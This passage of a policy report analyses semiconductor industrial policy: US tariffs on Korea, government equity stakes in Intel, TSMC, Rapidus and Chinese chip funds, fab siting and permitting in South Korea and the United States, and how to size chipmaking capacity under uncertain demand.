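Washington is also using tariffs against new capacity abroad. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed duties on 14 economies that it accuses of promoting excess manufacturing capacity. *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the agency's main example for South Korea was a planned cluster of four fabs, to which Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $299 billion). The proposal would bring the total tariff rate on Korean goods to 15%, and Washington warned that the rate could rise to 25% if talks don't ease its concerns about a chip oversupply. Seoul disputes that there is structural overcapacity.

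Chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment are largely exempt from these duties, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. The duties would therefore mostly affect South Korea's other exports. If the threat of them persuaded Seoul to withdraw support and the companies cut back their plans, the world would have less memory capacity in the 2030s. That might spare American memory makers such as Micron a glut, but it would hurt American buyers if AI demand kept growing. The Trade Representative must announce a final decision by 11 March 2027.

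## Public ownership of chipmakers

A government that pays for part of a plant can ask for shares in return, so that taxpayers collect some of the profit if the plant does well. This makes large payments to rich companies easier to defend, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more plants.

### Four kinds of ownership

The US government is, on paper, a passive shareholder in Intel, which means it owns part of the company but leaves decisions to the managers. A controlling shareholder can replace the managers and decide what the company builds. During the financial crisis, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Japan did much better with Renesas, which makes chips for cars. A state-backed fund bought 69% of the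 company in 2013 at ¥120 a share and had sold all its shares by the end of 2023, the last of them at many times that price.

A state investment fund holds stakes in many companies, so its gains on some can cover its losses on others. China has the largest such funds for chips. A government can also found a manufacturer, as Taiwan did with TSMC, and may own only a minority stake.

Government control could change whether the foundry in the $20 billion example builds. Managers who answer to ordinary shareholders build only if the chance of high demand is above 54%. A government in control could also count the $10 billion of benefits to other people and build if the chance is above 39%. But if the foundry built at a 40% chance, the other shareholders would lose money on average, and they would be reluctant to invest again unless the government compensated them.

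### Why equity on equal terms changes little

Suppose the government pays 35% of the plant's cost, or $7 billion, and takes 35% of its operating profit. The foundry pays $13 billion and keeps 65% of the profit, so it breaks even when 0.65 × (6 + 26*p*) = 13. Dividing both sides by 0.65 gives 6 + 26*p* = 20, which is the equation for a foundry with no support, so the break-even chance is still 54%.

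| Public money | Public share of profit | Foundry, high demand | Foundry, low demand | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | +$12bn | −$14bn | 54% |
| $7bn for shares on equal terms | 35% | +$7.8bn | −$9.1bn | 54% |
| $7bn for shares above their value | 21% | +$12.4bn | −$8.2bn | 40% |
| $7bn tax credit | None | +$19bn | −$7bn | 27% |

Public investment on equal terms shrinks the foundry's possible gain and possible loss by the same proportion. It can still help a foundry that a $14 billion loss would bankrupt, or one that can't raise the money to build. If a foundry sees a 60% chance of high demand but has only $13 billion, $7 billion of public money gets a worthwhile plant built, and taxpayers can expect to gain about $0.6 billion. Officials should ask why private investors turned down the same offer, since those investors may know something about the foundry's process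 that officials don't.

The government can instead pay more than the shares are worth. At a 40% chance of high demand, the plant's expected profit is $16.4 billion, and the foundry must keep about 79% of it to cover its $13 billion investment. The government then pays $7 billion for a share worth $3.4 billion, and the $3.6 billion difference equals the grant that would have closed the gap. Unlike a grant, the shares return $6.6 billion of the $7 billion to taxpayers if demand is high.

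A public shareholder might also change how customers or managers behave. If buyers trust a state-backed foundry more and their orders raise the chance of high demand from 40% to 55%, the foundry will build even on equal terms. This adds to world capacity only if those orders wouldn't have led another foundry to build.

### What the United States got from Intel

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, sets out the deal of 22 August 2025. The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion, made up of $5.7 billion not yet paid from Intel's grant for commercial fabs and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security. Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, 9.9% of the company, at an average price of $20.47. It put 158.7 million shares in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money arrives. The government therefore held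 only 5.5% of Intel in January 2026, according to Mint's *Intel’s Stock Meltdown Risks Eroding Trump-Endorsed Comeback*.

Intel had already won this money as grants, so the deal added nothing to the total. Intel issued the shares to the government below the market price, and President Trump valued them that day at about $11 billion.

In exchange, Intel got most of the cash sooner and no longer had to meet construction milestones. The government also gave up its right to recover money or share profits from the $2.2 billion it had already paid, according to GovCon Wire. These terms helped Intel, which had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and was behind schedule in Ohio. But they weakened its incentive to build, since the money no longer depended on finishing fabs.

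One clause does protect existing capacity. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. At Intel's share price on 1 December 2026, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $15 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to deter a sale of the foundry business, according to the Congressional Research Service. The clause could also deter a sale to an owner who would run the fabs better, and it doesn't require Intel to build anything.

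The government has no seat on Intel's board and must normally vote as the board recommends. It may vote as it likes on a few matters, including any proposal that would seriously harm its relationship with Intel.

### Intel since the deal

In January 2026 Intel still had no large outside customer for 14A, its next manufacturing process, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said yields were below his expectations. By June its prospects looked better. Nvidia had invested $5 billion in Intel, Apple had reached a preliminary agreement with it, and Intel had joined Terafab. The Daily Upside's *Brightening Prospects for Intel’s Foundry Drive Stock Gains* cites a Wall Street Journal report that all three deals followed meetings at which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged executives to work with Intel.

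This is the best evidence that the government's stake has changed customers' behaviour. However, TSMC was nearly sold out, so those companies had good reasons to talk to Intel anyway, and Lutnick could have made the same calls if the government had owned no shares.

Intel's foundry has so far earned little from outside customers. Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter, and $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions. If nearly all of those internal sales were the foundry's, outside customers paid it about $0.4 billion. The foundry's operating loss shrank from $2.3 billion to $1.9 billion in a year, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, writes that the factories are better run but that work on outside customers' projects is unfinished.

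Intel is spending more on capacity. It planned to invest about $20 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to *Intel-Aktie verliert ein Drittel an Wert* (2026), and its expansion plans again include Ohio. In the third quarter it sold $23 billion of new shares to private investors, more than two and a half times the value of the government deal. In December its finance chief said "We do not need to raise money", although some customers were considering buying shares or paying in advance, according to *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026). Even if Intel couldn't raise enough money privately in August 2025, that was no longer a reason for public equity by late 2026.

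The value of the government's Intel stake rose sharply and then fell by more than half. Intel's shares peaked at $142.35 on 30 June 2026, fell about 30% in one day in October after a weak forecast, and closed at $62.54 on 1 December. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) values the full 433.3 million shares at $61.7 billion at the peak and $27.1 billion in December. Taxpayers will have paid about $11.1 billion in total, including the earlier $2.2 billion, once all the Secure Enclave money has been paid.

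The rise in Intel's share price also distorted its accounts. Intel owes the escrowed shares at $20 each whatever their market price, so it records a paper loss when the price goes up. This explains most of the $11 billion net loss reported in dpa-AFX's *Intel Q2 Loss Widens, Revenue Jumps 25%* (2026).

A profit on the shares doesn't show that the deal added any capacity. Intel's data-centre revenue rose 78% in the year to the third quarter because customers wanted its server processors, and the shares would probably have risen without a public stake.

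### The arguments over the stake

Supporters argue that Intel is the only American company able to make leading-edge logic chips and that the country can't let it fail or sell its fabs. Gus Richard, an analyst at Northland Securities, called the fabs "a strategic asset to the US military" and advised Intel to use its government contacts to win commercial customers. According to CTech, Lutnick said Tan had told him he didn't want the CHIPS Act money as a handout. The stake also gives taxpayers an asset they can sell, which an ordinary grant would not.

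Critics object first to how the government got the shares. According to court documents in a shareholder's lawsuit, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said rejection would have consequences he couldn't predict (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

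Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of grant money. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the deal, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). The court set a hearing for 10 December 2026. Intel had warned investors that a court or a later government might find the deal unauthorised.

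In The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute says he fears that Intel will now make decisions to suit politicians. Intel says its turnaround remains independently run (Yu 2026, *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run*). Critics have much better evidence that the government forced the deal than that it has steered Intel since. The government's stake could still cause trouble for Intel abroad, where it earned 76% of its revenue in 2024. Intel warned shareholders that other countries might apply their foreign-subsidy laws to it.

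The deal may also make future grants less effective, because companies that have seen the government demand shares for money it had already awarded will value the next award at less than its face value. The government has also treated companies differently. GlobalFoundries, another grant winner, said it had not given up any shares, while the preliminary terms for USA Rare Earth included equity.

### How Taiwan founded TSMC

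Taiwan's government spent more than a decade building a chip industry before it founded TSMC in 1987. A public research institute, ITRI, licensed a manufacturing process from the American company RCA in 1976, trained engineers on it, and spun off a chipmaker called UMC in 1980.

Taiwan's government provided about 48% of TSMC's starting capital. The Dutch company Philips paid $58 million for a 27.5% stake and also contributed manufacturing technology and patent licences. Those figures imply total capital of about $210 million, around a hundredth of the price of a leading-edge fab today. In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller writes that Intel and Texas Instruments both declined to invest and that the government pressed wealthy Taiwanese to provide the rest.

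The technical goal was modest, since TSMC began about two generations behind the leaders. Its advantage was that it sold no chips of its own, so designers could hand over their plans without helping a competitor. Most early customers were foreign. Intel approved TSMC as a supplier in 1988, which reassured other companies. The government's development fund later sold most of its shares and now holds about 6% of TSMC.

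### Japan's attempt to catch up with Rapidus

Japan is attempting a much bigger technical jump with Rapidus, which eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded in August 2022 with a combined ¥7.3 billion. By the end of 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, more than 230 times as much. A November 2025 plan would bring public support to ¥2.9 trillion, or about $18 billion, by fiscal 2027.

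Most of that is research funding and doesn't buy shares. The government made its first equity investment, of ¥100 billion, in early 2026, alongside about ¥168 billion from some 30 companies. The government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions.

Rapidus aims to produce 2 nm chips in volume by March 2028, using technology from IBM. Before Rapidus started, the most advanced logic chips that Japanese chipmakers made in Japan were around 40 nm. Rapidus opened a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and showed working 2 nm transistors that July. This was quick, but a working transistor doesn't show that Rapidus can make large dies at a good yield.

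Finding customers is a bigger worry for Rapidus. It has announced development work with designers such as the AI chip company Tenstorrent, but by early 2026 it had not named a buyer committed to large volumes. Press accounts put its planned output at about 25,000 wafers a month, less than a third of TSMC's 2 nm capacity. At that volume, Rapidus would be a small supplier with high costs per wafer, although TSMC's full order book improves its chances of winning customers.

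Rapidus could not have raised this much privately, so a lack of capital is a real argument for public money. But the founders include companies that use a lot of chips, and their tiny first investment suggests they thought the odds were poor. Private investors contributed more in 2026, which is more encouraging.

Japan has lost public money on a chipmaker before. In 2009 a state-owned bank put ¥30 billion into Elpida, the country's last large DRAM maker, which went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought the company and still makes memory at Elpida's Hiroshima plant, so Japan kept the manufacturing capacity.

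### China's chip funds

China created its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024, for a total of roughly $95 billion. The finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies provided most of the money. The funds usually take minority stakes, often alongside city and provincial governments, whose investments are not included in the $95 billion.

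The OECD studied 21 large chip companies in *Measuring Distortions in International Markets* (2019). It found that Chinese government funds often bought shares on terms that private investors would not have accepted, and it saw a direct connection between these purchases and the construction of new fabs. This fits the example, in which an unwilling foundry builds when the government overpays for its shares. Because the subsidy is part of a share purchase, it doesn't appear in any budget as a grant.

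The funds have backed some technical successes. YMTC, founded in 2016, became a serious competitor in flash memory. SMIC, China's largest foundry, made a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 without EUV machines, which export controls keep out of China. But the Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for comparable processes and had less than a third of TSMC's yield. Huawei and other Chinese designers buy from SMIC partly because American rules keep them from using TSMC, so their orders don't prove that SMIC's chips could compete elsewhere.

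China fell far short of its 70% self-sufficiency goal for 2025. The research firm IC Insights estimated that chips made in China supplied about 17% of the Chinese market in 2021, and foreign companies' plants made more than half of those. Later estimates were higher but still well under 50%. Much of the new capacity is in older chips, where other countries now complain of a surplus.

Some failures were expensive. Tsinghua Unigroup, YMTC's former parent and one of the Big Fund's main partners, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through court-supervised restructuring. Wuhan Hongxin planned a fab costing about $20 billion with local government backing but collapsed without producing any chips commercially. In 2022, corruption investigators detained several people who had run the Big Fund or its management company.

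### Is TSMC the exception?

Other governments started chipmakers too. Singapore's state-owned technology group founded Chartered Semiconductor in 1987, the same year as TSMC, and it also became a foundry. Chartered lost money in most years after 2000. Abu Dhabi bought it for $1.8 billion in 2009, and it became part of GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018. Britain founded Inmos in 1978 and sold it six years later. Malaysia's Silterra struggled for two decades before its state owner sold it in 2021. Taiwan also helped found Vanguard in 1994 to make DRAM, but Vanguard abandoned memory and survived as a foundry for older chips.

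Chartered was also founded by a state, at the same time as TSMC and with a similar business, so those three things can't explain why TSMC succeeded. Management, the engineers ITRI had trained, Philips' technology and luck probably all mattered. If each state-founded chipmaker had only a one in ten chance of great success, there would be a 57% chance of at least one great success in eight attempts. TSMC's success therefore doesn't show that state founding usually works.

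A government can still profit overall if one success is large enough. Taiwan's original stake cost about $100 million. Invested elsewhere at 8% a year, it would have grown to about $2 billion by 2026. TSMC passed a market value of $1 trillion in 2025. At that value, the fund's remaining 6% is worth about $60 billion, enough to cover about 30 complete failures of the same size, including forgone returns, even without counting the shares the fund sold earlier.

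Rapidus is a far more expensive bet than TSMC was. If each attempt takes $18 billion of public money, even a success worth $60 billion would pay for only about three attempts, including the successful one. Rapidus also has to take orders away from TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whereas TSMC had almost no specialised competitors when it entered the business.

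## Sites, permits, power, water and workers

A chipmaker with plenty of money and customers still needs land, permits, electricity, water and skilled workers before it can make anything. Governments control much of this. South Korea has centred its 2026 chip programme on these needs, while problems with permits and workers have delayed several fabs in the United States.

### What a government can speed up

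Building a fab takes two to three years, according to C.C. Wei of TSMC. Before construction starts, someone has to assemble the land, get the permits and bring in power and water. A government can do most of this before any chipmaker commits. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Singapore's state agencies offer plots with roads and electricity already in place, as well as finished buildings with chilled water and gas.

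Once construction starts, officials can still train workers, admit specialists from abroad and approve equipment changes in advance. Intel made 150–200 changes at its fab in Aloha, Oregon, under one flexible air-pollution permit and saved hundreds of working days. But governments cannot get machines from ASML before they are built, or raise a new fab's yield by regulation.

Officials can't save time by accepting unreliable utilities. When the Texas power grid failed in February 2021, chip plants there shut down for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost more than $270 million.

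### How a saved year reduces demand risk

Suppose customers want the output of the $20 billion plant in 2031, and the foundry sees a 60% chance of high demand. If preparing the site and building the plant take five years, the foundry must decide in 2026, with an expected gain of $1.6 billion. If the government has the site ready and the work takes four years, the foundry can decide in 2027. If it knows by then whether demand is high, its expected gain rises to $7.2 billion. This is the same gain as in the earlier example of waiting, but here waiting a year doesn't delay the plant's opening.

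A foundry that sees a 40% chance of high demand would not build in 2026, but with a ready site it can wait and still open a plant in 2031 if demand turns out high.

The government takes on some of the risk instead. Suppose it spends $1 billion on the site, which the foundry repays only if it builds. At a 40% chance of high demand, taxpayers lose $0.6 billion on average, compared with $3.6 billion for the grant that would close the foundry's gap. This comparison makes the ready site look better than it is, because a year is rarely long enough to find out whether demand will be high. If the foundry learned nothing in that year, it would still refuse to build, and the government would own an empty site.

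### South Korea's plan and its many totals

On 29 June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung announced that Samsung and SK hynix would each build two memory fabs in the south-west, around Gwangju. The government also wants to double South Korea's DRAM output within five years. It chose the region partly because the power lines and rivers around Seoul can't support many more fabs, according to Seoul Shinmun's *전기·물·땅 ‘세 박자’ 착착… 광주 반도체 기지 ‘계획대로’* (2026).

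Reports of the programme's size range from 800 trillion won to more than 2,000 trillion because they count different things.

| Total, in trillion won | What it covers | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Four fabs in the south-west | Samsung and SK hynix, half each |
| 886 | The fabs, packaging plants (81) and local government spending (at least 5) | Mostly companies |
| 1,600 | Chips, AI data centres and robotics | Companies |
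| About 1,800 | The four fabs and 1,000 for data centres by 2035 | Mostly companies |
| 2,030 | Samsung's sites at Pyeongtaek and Yongin, near Seoul | Samsung |

The figure of 886 trillion won comes from a Reuters report carried by Financial Express. It includes only the low end of the 5–20 trillion won that local governments may spend. The total in Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to invest nearly $1.2 tln in chips, AI data centers* includes data centres as well as fabs. In November the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, put private investment alone at 1,600 trillion won, according to 세계일보's *정부 ‘3대 메가’ 속도전… “국가 성장 플랫폼 구축*. Both totals come to about $1.2 trillion only because the won rose against the dollar in between. Samsung's 2,030 trillion won, reported in The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant*, is for other sites and comes on top of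 its 400 trillion won for Gwangju.

A pledge is also weaker than a decision to build. When SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, visited the Gwangju site in October, he said the company would decide quickly once it judged that building there was possible.

In June the government promised 30 trillion won over 15 years for the whole chip industry, according to Qazinform's *South Korea unveils $518 billion plan for new semiconductor hub*. That is less than 4% of what the two companies have pledged for the four fabs. In August the government announced a fund of about 5 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for suppliers and chip designers, another 5 trillion in trade finance for suppliers, and 1 trillion over ten years for joint projects between large and small firms. Some of the August money may overlap with the 30 trillion.

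These sums do not show what the state will spend on infrastructure. Under a decree in force since 11 August, national and local government may pay between half and all of a chip cluster's infrastructure costs (iNews24, *대통령 직속 반도체특위 신설*, 2026). On 2 December the National Assembly also created a Future Fund to invest unexpected tax revenue from the chip boom. The government had proposed 162.3 trillion won for the fund. Its aims are future growth industries and regional development (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027*, 2026), so chips will get only part of it.

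### Land, water and power in Gwangju

The site is a military air base of 8.3 million square metres. The state already owns it, so it has no private landowners to compensate. But the air force has to leave first. The Straits Times' *South Korea to launch $4.5b chip fund, speed development of semiconductor hubs* reports that Lee told the defence ministry in August to move the base's functions by mid-2028.

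Officials plan to deliver 3.1 gigawatts of electricity to the site by the end of 2028 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2031. Water supply should start at 150,000 tonnes a day at the end of 2028 and later rise to 650,000, drawn from dams and recycled wastewater. The fabs and their suppliers should need about 600,000 tonnes a day by 2033. That is 150,000 tonnes per fab, roughly eight times VerWey's figure for a modern fab, partly because it includes suppliers. Planners therefore need the companies' own designs, since using a rule of thumb could badly underestimate demand.

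Gwangju wants the first wafers produced in June 2030. South Korean fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 620 days from the start of construction to production. At that pace, construction could begin as late as October 2028. The city plans to start work on about a quarter of the site, including land meant for an ammunition depot, before the whole base is empty.

The steps before construction are harder to predict. Neighbouring towns had refused to take the base for more than a decade. Muan County dropped its opposition after the chip announcement, but in July the move still needed a local referendum and talks with the United States, whose air force also uses the base. *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk* (Nam, 2026) quotes a vice minister who wants to cut preparation to two or three years, from the seven to nine it took to secure land in Yongin. The companies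 had wanted to keep expanding in Yongin, where they already have suppliers and can more easily persuade workers to move. The Gwangju fabs will need about 23,000 workers, 74% of them in technical jobs. The city has arranged training for 25,000 people by 2030, but new graduates won't have experience running a fab.

### The aim of opening fabs two years early

On 2 November Kim said he would bring the start of chip production forward by at least two years. Schedules for the projects already under way have moved up by less. Samsung aims to start its new packaging line at Onyang in June 2028, a year earlier than planned, and its first Yongin fab in 2029, one to two years earlier than planned, according to a company statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Samsung Electronics to advance start of chip factory in Yongin to 2029*.

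Even the Yongin date is tight. The state developer, Korea Land & Housing, is preparing the site so that Samsung can start building by 2028. At the average pace, Samsung would have to start by April 2028 to produce any chips in 2029.

SK hynix is further ahead on a separate site in Yongin, where it expects to start its first fab in the second half of 2027. A pipeline for 265,000 tonnes of water a day was due for completion in November. The next difficulty is the traffic expected from construction workers, so the company is expanding a car park to hold 20,000 vehicles, according to 안 (2026), in *‘팹(fab) 조기 가동’…용인반도체클러스터 거점 주차장 16만㎡→66만㎡*.

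Kim's plan depends partly on new laws. An amendment introduced in July would let officials handle permits, land compensation and site design at the same time instead of one after another. The government says this would cut the time needed to prepare a chip site from over ten years to under five. However, a late change to a permit could force engineers to redo the design.

A second bill would create special zones with shorter environmental reviews, combined permits and tax incentives. *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026) reports that the bill contains about 320 exemptions from existing rules, though officials hadn't counted how many were new. The ruling party introduced two versions on 20 and 21 October, one with looser labour rules and one without. The bill was still pending in mid-November, and SBS's *미래대응기금 신설·실거주 1주택 종부세 공제 14억…국회 통과* doesn't list it among the laws passed on 2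 December. The government hopes to name the first zones in the first half of 2027, so the bill can't yet have sped up any project.

### Landowners, environmental groups and unions

At Samsung's Yongin site, an environmental group says more than half of the landowners have rejected the compensation offered. Korea Land & Housing disputes this and says compensation is complete or nearly settled for 99% of the private land. But one of its managers told Ko (2026), in *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*, that 43% of owners had accepted and the rest had asked for a ruling on a higher price. So the group is right that most owners refused, but the developer may still get the land on time because it has the power to expropriate.

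People nearby also object to new pylons and to the fabs' demand for water. OhmyNews' *초광역특구법의 실체는 기업·소수 독점 특혜* (2026), written by a climate campaigner, quotes Jeong Rok, who helps lead a coalition against the zone bill. Jeong warned at a seminar that the bill would make it easier to build dams, put solar farms on farmland and keep the names of hazardous chemicals secret. Jeong estimated that the government's projects need 40 gigawatts of new power, the output of about 40 nuclear reactors. The chip clusters would need about 21 gigawatts of that, and nearly half of the total is for data centres.

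Unions object to the labour rules in one version of the bill, which would exempt highly paid researchers from the 52-hour limit on the working week and let firms keep workers on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two. They fear that such exceptions will become normal. The chip industry's trade body replies that research work comes in bursts, for example when engineers are trying to improve yield (조, in *반도체산업협회, R&D 근로시간 특례 환영…법안 통과 촉구*). That may be true, but longer hours for researchers won't speed up construction of a water main to Gwangju. The National Assembly could still shorten the permit process by passing the version without the labour changes.

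In OhmyNews' *첫 삽 뜬 메가프로젝트, 속도를 국가경쟁력으로 바꿔야* (2026), a researcher at a state economic institute argues that local consent and environmental protection are preconditions for stable investment rather than obstacles to it. Planning power and water early can help both residents and chipmakers. If officials publish a power line's route before they order the cable, residents can still get the line moved or buried, and the chipmaker is less likely to face a lawsuit halfway through construction. Officials in Gwangju are considering burying 23 kilometres of line along a river and a road. Some of the water would come from a reservoir that serves farms, and farmers need to know before a drought who will get less water.

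### Permits and workers in the United States

VerWey found that American fabs took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to production in the 2010s, up from 665 in the 1990s. Taiwan's took 642. He partly blames permits. Federal environmental impact reviews averaged 4.5 years across all types of projects, not just fabs, and air-pollution permits could take 12–18 months.

His construction data don't fit this explanation very well, because the count begins when building starts, and by then a company has usually obtained its main permits. Slow permits would therefore mostly add time before those 918 days. A shortage of experienced builders better explains much of the nine-month gap with Taiwan, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give it as one cause.

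In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install chipmaking equipment. It planned to bring workers from Taiwan, but the council representing the site's unions objected. That December they reached an agreement in which TSMC would support a training programme and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. CHIPS Act awards for commercial fabs included only $293 million for training, about 1% of the total.

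The Building Chips in America Act of 2024 exempted some projects with CHIPS Act funding from federal environmental review. Micron still needed a review for its site in Clay, New York, where it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland.

Micron has postponed its first fab there from 2028 to late 2030. The company said it did so after seeing how long other fabs took, including TSMC's in Arizona. The county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies, and other reports said that federal officials' comments on the environmental plans had also delayed the project. Work began in January 2026, but Micron has since faced legal challenges, and residents want binding promises on wetlands and toxic chemicals.

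### Legal, physical and commercial delays

| Project | Cause of delay or risk | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Yongin | Landowners want more compensation | Legal |
| Gwangju fabs | Consent for the air base's move; the move itself, power lines and pipes | Legal and physical |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | Too few skilled installers | Physical |
| Micron, New York | Wetlands review; shortages of labour and supplies | Legal and physical |
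| Intel, Ohio | Too few customers | Weak demand |

A new law can shorten legal delays, though it may leave residents worse off. Shortening physical delays takes money and an early start, because a government can't train engineers or build power lines at short notice. Other delays come from waiting for a grant, as Samsung did in Texas, and officials can fix these by deciding faster.

Faster permits would do little to speed up Intel's postponed Ohio fab, because Intel needs customers for it first. When orders are weak, a delay may even be sensible, for the same reason that waiting can be worthwhile in the $20 billion example.

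## How much capacity to plan for, and who pays for a surplus

A country that can build fabs faster still has to decide how many it wants. Planning too few leaves buyers short of chips, but someone has to pay for any surplus plants that sit underused.

### From a forecast to a number of wafers

Suppose officials in 2026 expect buyers in 2030 to want as much new computing power as 12 million of today's accelerators provide. They also expect a 2030 accelerator to do three times the work of today's, so buyers would need 4 million, each with two logic dies. At 60 dies per wafer, 70% yield and 90% utilisation, as in the first section's example, the country would need capacity for about 17,600 wafers a month.

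Demand, efficiency and yield are all guesses, and the table shows what happens if they err in the same direction.

| | Low need | Central estimate | High need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, in today's accelerators | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Work done by a 2030 accelerator, compared with today's | 3.6 times | 3 times | 2.4 times |
| Yield | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| **Wafers a month** | **9,600** | **17,600** | **32,200** |

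No guess is off by more than 25%, but the errors multiply, so the highest result is more than three times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely. If each guess independently had a one in four chance of matching the right-hand column, all three would match it only one time in 64. Some errors also offset each other, since more efficient accelerators make computing cheaper and people may then buy more of it.

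Construction time adds another error. If the need for wafers grows by 20% a year, a target that was right for 2030 will be 17% too low for a fab that opens in 2031. If the boom has ended by then, the fab will be too big.

### An estimate from 2022

Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, made a calculation of this kind for Georgetown's CSET before Congress funded the CHIPS Act. He wanted the United States to have enough leading-edge logic capacity to meet all its own demand until about 2027.

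TSMC had built capacity for about 250,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nm in four years. Hunt assumed that TSMC made half of the world's leading-edge chips, so the world needed 250,000 wafers a month of new capacity every two years. He increased this figure by 5% a year and assigned a quarter of it to the United States. This came to 69,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in 2023 and 76,000 at 2 nm in 2025, or about two fabs for each generation, each with a capacity of 35,000 wafers a month. He proposed two fabs for TSMC and one each for Intel and Samsung, since chips made by one company can't quickly replace those made by another. He estimated the public cost at $23 billion.

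The first step of Hunt's estimate is the weakest, because he inferred demand from what TSMC had built. If TSMC had been building too little, his estimate of demand would have been too low. He cited the chip industry's growth in 2020 for his growth rate. He took the American share of demand from sales of all kinds of chips, and acknowledged that it could be too high or too low for leading-edge logic. Growth of 15% a year would have raised the number of fabs the country needed for the 2 nm generation from 2.2 to 3.1. An American share of a third instead of a quarter would have raised it to 2.9, and both changes together would have raised it to 4.2.

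The forecast of 5% annual growth was fairly accurate for four years. World chip sales were about $556 billion in 2021, and at that rate would have reached $676 billion in 2025. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) proposal puts the actual figure at $701 billion, so a planner who checked the forecast at the end of 2025 would have thought it was working. But the Commission expects sales to pass $1 trillion in 2026, when 5% growth would have brought them to only $710 billion. Much of that jump comes from higher memory prices, so the number of logic wafers has grown by less.

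AI hardly appears in Hunt's figures. To divide the fabs among the three companies, he counted about 265 million devices sold in the United States in 2021, of which roughly 3 million were servers. One Rubin accelerator takes up as much of a wafer as about seven PC processors, by the wafer figures earlier in this report. A count of devices therefore misses most of the growth in demand.

Construction has also been slower than he assumed. TSMC's second Arizona fab, which will use a 3 nm process, is due to start volume production in the second half of 2027, four years after the date he gave for that generation. CHIPS Act awards to Intel, TSMC and Samsung came to about $19 billion, less than he proposed, but companies can also claim the tax credit.

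### When to stop adding capacity

Officials who can't predict demand can still estimate how likely different levels of demand are. They should add capacity until the chance that buyers will want the last unit equals the cost of that unit divided by its value if buyers want it.

Suppose the capacity to make one more wafer a month costs a firm 60 and brings it 100 if buyers use it. Demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000 wafers a month. The firm should stop adding capacity when the chance that the last unit will be used falls to 60/100, or 60%, which happens at 140,000 wafers a month. If each used unit also brings other people a benefit of 20, its full value is 120, so the chance needs to be only 60/120, or 50%, and the best total capacity rises to 150,000.

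| Capacity, wafers a month | Chance that buyers want the last unit | Average idle capacity | Firm's average gain | Everyone's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 0 | 4.00 million | 6.00 million |
| 140,000 | 60% | 8,000 | 4.80 million | 7.44 million |
| 150,000 | 50% | 12,500 | 4.75 million | 7.50 million |
| 160,000 | 40% | 18,000 | 4.60 million | 7.44 million |
| 170,000 | 30% | 24,500 | 4.35 million | 7.26 million |
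| 200,000 | 0% | 50,000 | 3.00 million | 6.00 million |

This doesn't justify building for the highest forecast. With a capacity of 200,000, buyers would never go short, but a quarter of the capacity would be idle on average, and the total gain to everyone would be no larger than if the firm had built only 100,000. Even building 190,000 would make sense only if each used unit were worth 600, because buyers would want the last unit just 10% of the time. For a used unit to be worth that much, the benefit to other people would have to be 500, five times what the firm earns.

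Getting the total exactly right also matters little, because going from 140,000 to 150,000 adds less than 1% to everyone's gain. Officials shouldn't spend much effort or money on closing that gap. They could lose far more by setting the target much too high.

Real demand doesn't have fixed limits, and a small chance of enormous demand would justify somewhat more capacity. The example also holds prices fixed, whereas a real surplus pushes them down. And the firm might build less than 140,000, either because it fears bankruptcy or because it profits from scarcity.

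### Europe's 20%

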